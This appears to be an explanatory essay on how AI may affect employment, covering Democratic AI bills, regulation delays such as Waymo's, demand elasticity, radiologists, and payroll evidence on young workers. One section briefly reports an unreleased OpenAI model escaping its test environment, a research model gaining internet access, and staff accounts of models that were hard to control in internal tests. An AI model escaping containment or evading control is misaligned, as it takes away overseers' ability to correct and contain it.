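Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They plan bills to protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, require independent testing of advanced AI, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. None of these plans would stop an employer from replacing staff with AI.

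Their indirect effects could either slow adoption or speed it up. Mandatory testing could delay new models. Clearer liability might make AI companies more cautious about what they sell, but it could also speed up adoption, because the wholesaler and its AI supplier would no longer have to negotiate over who pays for the agent's mistakes.

The bills also have to get past President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

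Federal proposals that deal directly with jobs would mostly help people after they lose their jobs. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to expand unemployment insurance. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, while the current standard is up to 26 weeks. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the new Senate majority, is a co-sponsor. A bipartisan pair of senators wants better data on how AI affects work (*Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, Roll Call, 2026).

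### When companies or governments hold back the strongest models

A licence protects one occupation, but employers hiring for any occupation have to wait if the AI they need isn't for sale. This delay could occur even after the capability date, if a company had a model that could do most office work but used it only internally.

OpenAI slowed its own development twice in 2026. In August, it paused some of its training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited, as a reason for caution, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from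 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra on office work by October. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Future delays could be much longer. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

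OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither company announced a lasting halt.

Restricting the strongest models to internal use would delay automation less than it seems if AI companies still sold the models' work. Mills describes a proposal to keep these models inside the companies while giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. The wholesaler could then send its accounts to such a product without using the model directly. Companies could also use their best models to develop safer ones, and a competitor might release a model comparable to the restricted ones.

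Governments can restrict AI faster than the pace of legislation suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline that day, less than a week after releasing Fable 5 to the public. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with security concerns. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

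Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases.

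A delay of a few weeks, or even a month for every new model, hardly affects a forecast for the 2030s. The June order matters more as a precedent, because it showed that the government could take a leading model away from all its customers in an afternoon. An AI-related disaster could lead to an order that lasts for years.

### Waymo and the ten-year lag

Alexander thinks there is about an even chance that the diffusion gap will last longer than ten years, and he attributes almost all of that chance to regulation. But Astral Codex Ten also cites Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as a counterexample, since regulation has delayed it by only about five years.

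Waymo's history in California roughly fits that figure. The state allowed it to test cars without a driver on public roads in October 2018, and nearly five years later, in August 2023, allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Regulation didn't cause all of that delay, though. In Arizona, where the rules were much looser, Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the general public until October 2020. California's approval came less than three years after that, and some of the gap may be because San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs of Phoenix.

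For office work, the logistic curve gives a way to estimate the effect of existing law. The diffusion gap ends when AI does half of knowledge work, so AI doesn't need to enter every occupation. If it did none of the work of licensed people, it would have to do about 68 percent of everyone else's. If it also did none of the work in government or in the jobs where a named person must answer for errors, it would have to do about 87 percent of the rest. The extra time this takes depends on how long AI needs to go from 10 to 90 percent of the work that it is free to do:

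| Time to go from 10 to 90 percent | Extra delay if AI does no licensed work | Extra delay if AI does no protected work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 years | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |

These figures are close to worst cases, because AI can do most of a lawyer's work while a lawyer still signs it. They also count each person equally, although protected workers may do more or less work than others.

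Alexander's claim that regulation is almost the only cause of very long lags therefore looks too strong if it refers only to existing law. If AI spreads quickly where the law allows it, current rules add only a year or two. If it spreads slowly, they can add much more, but slow reorganisation also causes a large part of the delay. Factories and telephone exchanges took about 20 years or more to pass the halfway point in adopting new technology, mainly for reasons other than regulation. The claim is more plausible if it includes future laws, since a legislature could require human staff in occupations that now have no protection.

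Alexander, by contrast, expects AI's success in unregulated jobs to produce enough evidence of safety to win approval in regulated ones. Waymo's record in Arizona gave California's regulators that kind of evidence. If an AI had kept thousands of companies' books accurately for several years, the case for letting it audit them would be stronger.

Professions may resist such evidence more than taxi regulators did, because lawyers and accountants have a large say in their own licensing rules, while taxi drivers had no say in Waymo's permits. AI's success in unregulated jobs could also create opposition if it puts many people out of work. In a Reuters poll published in October 2026, most American voters already wanted the government to write new rules for AI. Alexander's argument seems likely to hold if AI first spreads by taking over the work of people who retire, but mass layoffs of clerks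 and programmers would make new legal barriers more likely, including in jobs that now have none.

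## Would cheaper services create enough demand to keep people employed?

Workers in occupations without legal protection could still keep their jobs if AI made services so cheap that people bought far more of them. But if AI did 90 percent of the work, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people employed. Few services seem likely to grow that much, so in most office occupations new demand would probably reduce the loss of jobs without preventing it. Radiologists, the usual example of an occupation that survived AI, haven't yet faced automation on that scale.

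### What people go without

Many people would like a lawyer, a private tutor or custom software but can't afford one. If AI cuts the price, they may become customers, and employment may hold steady or grow for a while. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Similarly, the number of telephone operators rose during the 1920s while AT&T was automating its exchanges.

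The unmet need for legal help is well documented. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that seriously affected them. If they got enough help for all of these problems, the number adequately handled would be 12.5 times as high.

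But price explains only part of this gap. According to the corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, people looked for legal help with only a quarter of their serious problems. For 74 percent of all their problems, they thought a lawyer couldn't help or weren't sure. Of those who went without legal help for at least one problem, 46 percent gave cost as a reason. If cheaper help solved only 46 percent of the unmet problems, the number of problems that get adequate help would rise about sixfold. This estimate is rough because the 46 percent is a share of people, not problems.

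Other research gives cost a smaller role. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur found that Americans rarely mentioned cost when explaining why they had dealt with a legal problem on their own, as Chamberlain (2014) reports in *Many solve civil justice problems on their own, rarely involving attorneys*. In a British survey described in Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*, 29 percent of those who had considered going to court and decided against it blamed the expense of a lawyer, and 28 percent thought court would be too stressful.

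The measured gap in medicine is much smaller. A federal agency projects that the United States will be short 141,160 full-time physicians in 2028, according to the American College of Radiology. The country would then have 89 percent of the doctors it needs, so closing the gap would take only about 12 percent more medical work. If care were nearly free, people might want far more of it, such as longer appointments or a second opinion on every diagnosis, but the projection doesn't measure that demand.

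The consulting firm BCG says companies have a persistent unmet need for digital products and new features. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the surge of new apps in 2025 didn't increase people's total app use, so any large unmet demand for software is more likely to be for programs that companies build for themselves.

### How much demand would have to grow

A simple formula shows how much new demand it would take to keep people's working hours unchanged. If AI does a share *s* of the work, then

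human hours = (1 − s) × output

where hours and output are both multiples of their level before AI. With *s* at 0.9, each unit of output takes a tenth of the human work it used to take, so output has to rise tenfold.

Whether it does depends on the price. Suppose AI costs 3 percent as much as a person for the work it takes over, as Redwood Research estimated for METR's tasks. The cost of the service is then

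0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127

of what it was, a fall of 87 percent. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If it stays constant at ε, and firms pass on the whole saving, output rises to 0.127^(−ε) times its old level. Setting this equal to ten gives

ε = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.127) ≈ 1.12

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would buy only 2.8 times as much, and human hours would fall to 28 percent of their old level.

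| Price elasticity | Human hours when AI does 50% of the work | When AI does 90% | When AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 28% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 79% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 135% | 221% | 126% |

If AI costs 3 percent as much as human labor, human work hours in a service start falling when AI takes over the first task, unless the price elasticity of demand is above about 1.03. Unmet demand can therefore delay job losses only in services above that level. In other services, it makes the losses smaller but doesn't postpone them.

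Even an elasticity of 1.5 doesn't protect jobs indefinitely. Hours of human work more than double at first, but they fall to 18 percent of their old level once AI does 99.9 percent of the work. The price can't fall below the cost of the AI, so demand eventually stops growing while the share of work left for people keeps shrinking.

The calculation relies on several assumptions that make the outlook for jobs seem better than it may be:

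- **Firms pass on the whole saving.** If they pass on only half, the price falls by 44 percent, and the elasticity needed to keep hours unchanged rises from 1.12 to 4.
- **The price consists only of labour.** If 40 percent of it pays for things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as rent and insurance, the elasticity needed is 3.1.
- **The elasticity stays the same however far the price falls.** Economists usually estimate it from much smaller changes than 87 percent. Suppose demand rises in a straight line as the price falls. A service with an elasticity of 1.5 at today's price would then sell only 2.3 times as much, and human hours would fall to 23 percent.

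The formula also leaves out some changes that would help workers. Customers may buy more because AI makes a service faster or better, even if the price stays the same. Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population.

### Estimates for particular services

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, cites a study that put the elasticity of demand for teachers in Wisconsin at 0.72. Under the assumptions above, human hours would fall to 44 percent of their old level if AI did 90 percent of the work. Teaching is hard to automate to that extent because much of it needs an adult in the room, but the figure suggests that schools wouldn't expand teaching nearly enough to make up for the lost hours.

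Richmond also used GPT-5.4 to estimate the elasticity for each of more than 900 occupations. The estimates were 0.8 for home health aides and cleaners and 0.7 for childcare workers, all below the level needed to keep hours from falling. Software developers and graphic designers had some of the highest estimates.

These estimates are rough. They are the model's guesses about how much more customers would buy within two or three years if the price fell by 10 percent, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an 87 percent cut. The model estimated an elasticity of only 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, about half the figure from Wisconsin, so its other estimates may also be too low. Richmond describes elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework.

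The wholesaler's bookkeeping shows why demand for office work can be inelastic. The number of invoices depends on how much the wholesaler buys, and it won't buy more stock just because bookkeeping is cheaper. It might ask for weekly reports instead of monthly ones, or chase late payers it used to ignore, but it would struggle to find a use for ten times as much bookkeeping.

### Why the remaining human work can become more valuable

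People who keep their jobs may earn more, because the tasks AI can't do start to limit how much a firm can produce. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others, and failing at one can spoil the whole result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

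Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, works through what happens when AI takes over part of such a job. Suppose an accountant divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If each has a quality of 1, the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over three of the tasks, and the accountant spends the whole week on the fourth, which reaches a quality of 4. Even if AI does its three tasks only 70 percent as well as the accountant did, the result is

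0.7³ × 4 ≈ 1.37

The accountant now produces 37 percent more and may be able to ask for higher pay. The real gain would usually be smaller, because talking to a client for four times as long rarely makes the advice four times as good.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs, though. If each accountant can serve more clients but the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs fewer accountants. Imas therefore concludes again that employment grows only if demand is elastic enough.

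The effect on pay also depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that removing tasks can raise or lower the expertise the rest of a job requires. If AI enters the invoices and leaves the clerk to settle disputes, the job becomes more skilled and probably better paid, but fewer people can do it. If AI settles the disputes and leaves the clerk to scan paper, more people can do the job and the pay falls. Wages and employment can therefore move in opposite directions.

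### When AI can do the remaining work too

This protection disappears once AI can do the last human task well enough. A firm also has the strongest reason to automate that task. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay someone to do them, whereas automating the only task left saves the whole salary.

A job could therefore become more valuable for years and then disappear quickly. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

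People may lose a task even while they are better at it than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, where AI can complete several in a row without handing the work back to a person. Suppose a wholesaler's AI can read an invoice, match it to an order and pay it, but a clerk is slightly better at judging whether the price is right. If having the clerk check every price costs more than the extra accuracy is worth, the wholesaler will let AI do that step too.

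New customers may also choose a service with no person in it. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work for a law firm's existing clients, and demand for legal help rises tenfold, but nine out of ten new customers use only AI. Human hours then fall to 19 percent of their old level, whereas under the simple formula they would stay the same. New customers seem likely to use only AI for much of the justice gap. Someone who never thought of calling a lawyer about a debt may well ask a chatbot, and may then never need a lawyer.

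The Jevons paradox can hold for AI without increasing demand for workers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies it to computing power and shows that a lower price per token raises total spending on tokens if demand is elastic enough, but that spending pays for chips and electricity. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that, for the paradox to protect employment, the technology must also be a poor substitute for the worker. An AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs wouldn't meet that condition in most of them.

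### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet* (2026) recounts. Radiologists seemed an obvious target because they work with digital images and much of their work is recognising patterns.

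But the number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, rose 17 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that radiologists' average income reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

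The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's speech, thinks this should make people more confident about other jobs. He compares radiologists to the canary miners used to detect poisonous gas. A canary can die for many reasons, but if it is alive, the air is probably safe.

The comparison is less convincing because AI has not yet taken over most of the reading of scans. According to Mousa, most AI tools for radiology in 2025 could detect only one condition in one type of image, and a 2024 investigation found that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Newer general-purpose models may be able to do more of the work, but they came too late to affect these employment figures.

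Waiting times also suggest that AI hadn't made reading scans much quicker. Medicare patients' average wait for a scan to be read rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. For CT scans, the wait roughly quadrupled. If AI had greatly increased the number of scans each radiologist could read, waits should have fallen unless demand grew even faster.

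Demand for radiology grew, but much more slowly than it would need to under heavy automation to keep people employed. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Faster and cheaper imaging contributed, as did an ageing population and wider insurance coverage. At that rate, caseloads would take about 70 years to grow tenfold.

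A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on things like supervising examinations, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation and none of the other work, output would have to rise by 56 percent to keep radiologists' total hours unchanged. That would take about 14 years at the recent growth rate. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their time reading scans, so AI could replace more of their work.

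Official and professional projections don't seem to allow for automation on this scale. ACR's research institute expects the number of radiologists to grow by 20.9 percent by 2055, and the number of scans by 17 to 25 percent, depending on the type. If AI did all the interpretation by then, 25 percent more scans would require only 80 percent as many radiologists as today.

Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis made by software alone. The head of New York City's public hospitals, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though the article disputes this. If he is right, demand alone can't explain why radiologists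 still have their jobs.

Radiology's switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s gives better evidence about demand. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans within a year. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Americans with insurance had 60 percent more scans per person in 2008 than in 2000, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

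Even this success doesn't imply that demand is very elastic. If shorter waits caused the whole increase in scans, halving the wait raised demand by 60 percent, an elasticity of about 0.7 with respect to waiting time. Reading 60 percent more scans would take about a quarter more hours at Vancouver's productivity gain for X-rays, but about a fifth fewer at its gain for CT. These calculations combine data from one Canadian hospital with American national figures, so they give only rough estimates.

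Extra scans may also be worth less than earlier ones. Over five years, emergency doctors at one large medical centre ordered 67 percent more CT scans of blood vessels for patients with headache or dizziness, while the share of scans that showed a problem fell, according to ACR. Insurers may eventually refuse to pay for such scans, which would limit growth in demand.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiology offers a reassuring lesson for most jobs, unless AI comes to match people's general abilities. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 predict something close to that.

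### Where demand has room to grow

BCG's 2026 analysis of 165 million US jobs tries to identify which occupations could benefit from new demand. It compares changes in each industry's prices with changes in its output, after adjusting for economic growth, and classes demand as expandable where output responds strongly to price. It also looks for persistently high job openings, which suggest that employers can't meet the demand they already have.

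In 43 percent of jobs, BCG estimates that AI could automate at least 40 percent of the work. It divides these jobs by whether AI would mainly help workers or replace them, and by whether demand can grow:

| | Demand can grow | Demand is limited |
|---|---|---|
| AI mainly helps workers | 5% of all jobs, such as software engineers | 14%, such as content marketers |
| AI mainly replaces workers | 12%, such as insurance sales agents | 12%, such as call-centre staff |

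Demand is limited in about 60 percent of these highly automatable jobs. In call centres, for example, customers don't have more billing problems when calls become cheaper to handle. BCG expects 10 to 15 percent of all US jobs to be vulnerable to elimination over four to five years. BCG assumes that where AI replaces workers but demand can grow, new demand saves at most half of the jobs that would otherwise be lost.

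BCG's method probably identifies saturated markets better than it predicts how far other markets can grow. Prices and output can change together for many reasons, and an industry's average may not apply to each of its occupations. Job openings show that employers want more workers at today's prices, but they don't show that customers would buy ten times as much if prices fell sharply.

Richmond's framework for OpenAI also finds few jobs that new demand would protect. It combines the estimated elasticities with how much of each job AI could do and whether the law, personal contact or physical work requires a human. It divides US jobs into four groups:

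- **18 percent** have a higher risk of automation in the short term.
- **24 percent** may decline in number, although people remain necessary for important tasks.
- **12 percent** could grow because lower costs bring in more demand.
- **46 percent** are likely to change less.

The first three groups contain 54 percent of jobs, and fewer than a quarter of those jobs could grow. Richmond also warns that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that demand couldn't keep up, even in occupations where demand is elastic.

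Both classifications are more useful for the years before AI can do most knowledge work than for the years after. BCG bases its framework on today's AI and says it would have to revise it if AI matched people at open-ended work requiring judgement. Software engineers would then move to the group that AI mainly replaces. BCG expects that a smaller number of senior engineers would produce much more software.

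Neither analysis is a forecast of total employment, because new jobs may appear in other occupations. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers in the earlier example would buy 2.8 times as much of the service but spend 64 percent less on it. They could spend the savings on something else, including services that require people to be physically present.

Medical imaging already has a shortage of such workers. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who position patients and take the scans. That is roughly 600 fewer than normal for a labour market of its size, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Jones helps run workforce programmes at a large hospital system that is trying to recruit technologists, so has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage. If AI made reading scans cheaper, hospitals would probably need even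 more technologists. But the hospital system's training programme takes 18 months, so an accounts clerk who lost a job to AI couldn't fill one of these posts straight away.

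## What has happened to jobs and pay so far?

By late 2026, AI had not caused a visible fall in total US employment. The clearest sign of an effect is among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment has grown in other occupations but fallen in those most exposed to AI, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. There is less evidence on pay, and studies contradict each other.

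### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

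Among workers of all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among those aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one level by the other gives the size of the gap:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. In July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. But employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent.

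The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But employers cut hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others.

The effect on young workers' jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies a conversation with Claude as automation if the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation if the two work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. They found no such difference for augmentation. They suggest this is because AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate offers, than knowledge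 from experience, such as which supplier bills twice in December.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures monthly on a dashboard covering 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers in November 2022. According to its October 2026 update, employment in the most exposed group fell over the past year by 5.4 percent for women aged 22 to 25 and 3.1 percent for men of that age. The combined fall is a little over 4 percent if the sample has similar numbers of each. But young women's employment also fell by 3.6 percent in the least exposed group, so exposure to AI may explain only a small part of their recent losses.

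ADP's customers aren't typical of the whole economy, and a national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at ADP's customers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Some of this may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. But young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may also have found office jobs in hospitals and schools.

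Studies that use other data also disagree, including two contrasted in a June research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors through 2024. Tucker, using government records, found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's launch, though some of that trend may have begun earlier.

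### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

AI is a doubtful explanation for a fall in hiring that began in 2022, when it could do very little office work. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates steeply that March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by three Stanford researchers, cites two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two events. Brookings describes the same pattern in job postings and the argument that its timing fits interest rates better than AI. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train new employees.

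Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms that had used ADP since 2018. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in growth (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
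|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of graduates | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Accounting for interest rates does not change the result, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rise affected office work.

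Over-hiring explains much of the fall in young workers' employment since 2020 but little of the fall since 2022. In mid-2020, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 13 points higher, relative to the least exposed, than before the pandemic. By November 2022 it had lost that gain, and in total it has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes the results little.

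Remote work is harder to rule out. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the estimate most. It halves the estimated gap and leaves open the possibility that there is none. If AI is best at what universities teach, it should affect occupations with many graduates first, so the adjustment would remove part of AI's own effect and make the estimate too small. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

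An earlier version of the research found that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. That timing fits an effect of AI better, since models had improved and many more people were using them by then. AI has probably caused some of the widening since 2024 and little of it before then. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

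### Conflicting evidence on unemployment

Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", but that the effect on entry-level jobs was real and growing (quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found even less sign of an effect in July, despite warnings of mass job losses from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, with roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. McCrory also found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers.

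SIEPR reached a similar result with a different measure of exposure. From 2022 to 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found the opposite. In this November study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations weren't losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. A simple formula shows how this raises unemployment:

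unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. If *s* is 1.2 percent and *f* is 27 percent, the unemployment rate settles at 4.3 percent. If *f* falls by a tenth, the unemployment rate rises to 4.7 percent, even with no extra layoffs.

The studies probably disagree partly because they measure exposure to AI differently. Kaymak sorted occupations by what AI can do, and McCrory by what people use Claude to automate. SIEPR used an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The differences in unemployment are so small that moving a few large occupations from one group to another could change the result.

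Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Studies of graduates avoid this problem, but their findings conflict too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

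Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They expected that summer to be the first when AI was used widely enough at work for its effects on graduates to show. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

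Both studies could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so results for nursing and teaching graduates could offset those for computer science graduates. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, but their lower pay would show up in the Census Bureau's study as a fall in earnings.

The Budget Lab at Yale used a broader test. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. Writing for Brookings, its researchers reported a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. That period ended in mid-2025, before agents became useful for long tasks, so we can't infer much from the result about the effect of today's AI.

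### Why totals can miss an early effect

Even a large effect on young workers barely changes total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment in these groups would have been 21 percentage points higher if it had grown like the rest. The missing jobs as a share of all employment are therefore roughly

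0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percent. Spread over more than three and a half years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in the economy can easily hide. Fortune (2026) reported that, across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations shrank by only 0.2 percent in the year to April 2026, while it grew by 0.1 percent in the least exposed.

Firms can also cut a lot of jobs by not replacing people who leave. If employers filled only half of the expected openings for accounts clerks, the number of clerks would fall by almost 5 percent a year without anyone claiming unemployment benefits.

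Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at ADP's customers fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs they lost in exposed ones. People who can't get one kind of job often take another. Some of these workers may be worse off, but employment figures don't measure that.

### Why announced "AI layoffs" are weak evidence

Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Outlook Business reported in June 2026 that AI had become the most cited reason. But nobody checks these explanations, and companies have an incentive to blame AI, because investors would rather hear that a company became more efficient than that it hired too many people. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were already overstaffed.

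Companies can also lay people off because of AI without automating their work. According to SIEPR, some seem to have cut staff to free up cash to invest in AI. A software company that lays off 500 people to pay for computing power could truthfully say AI was the reason, even if no agent took over their tasks.

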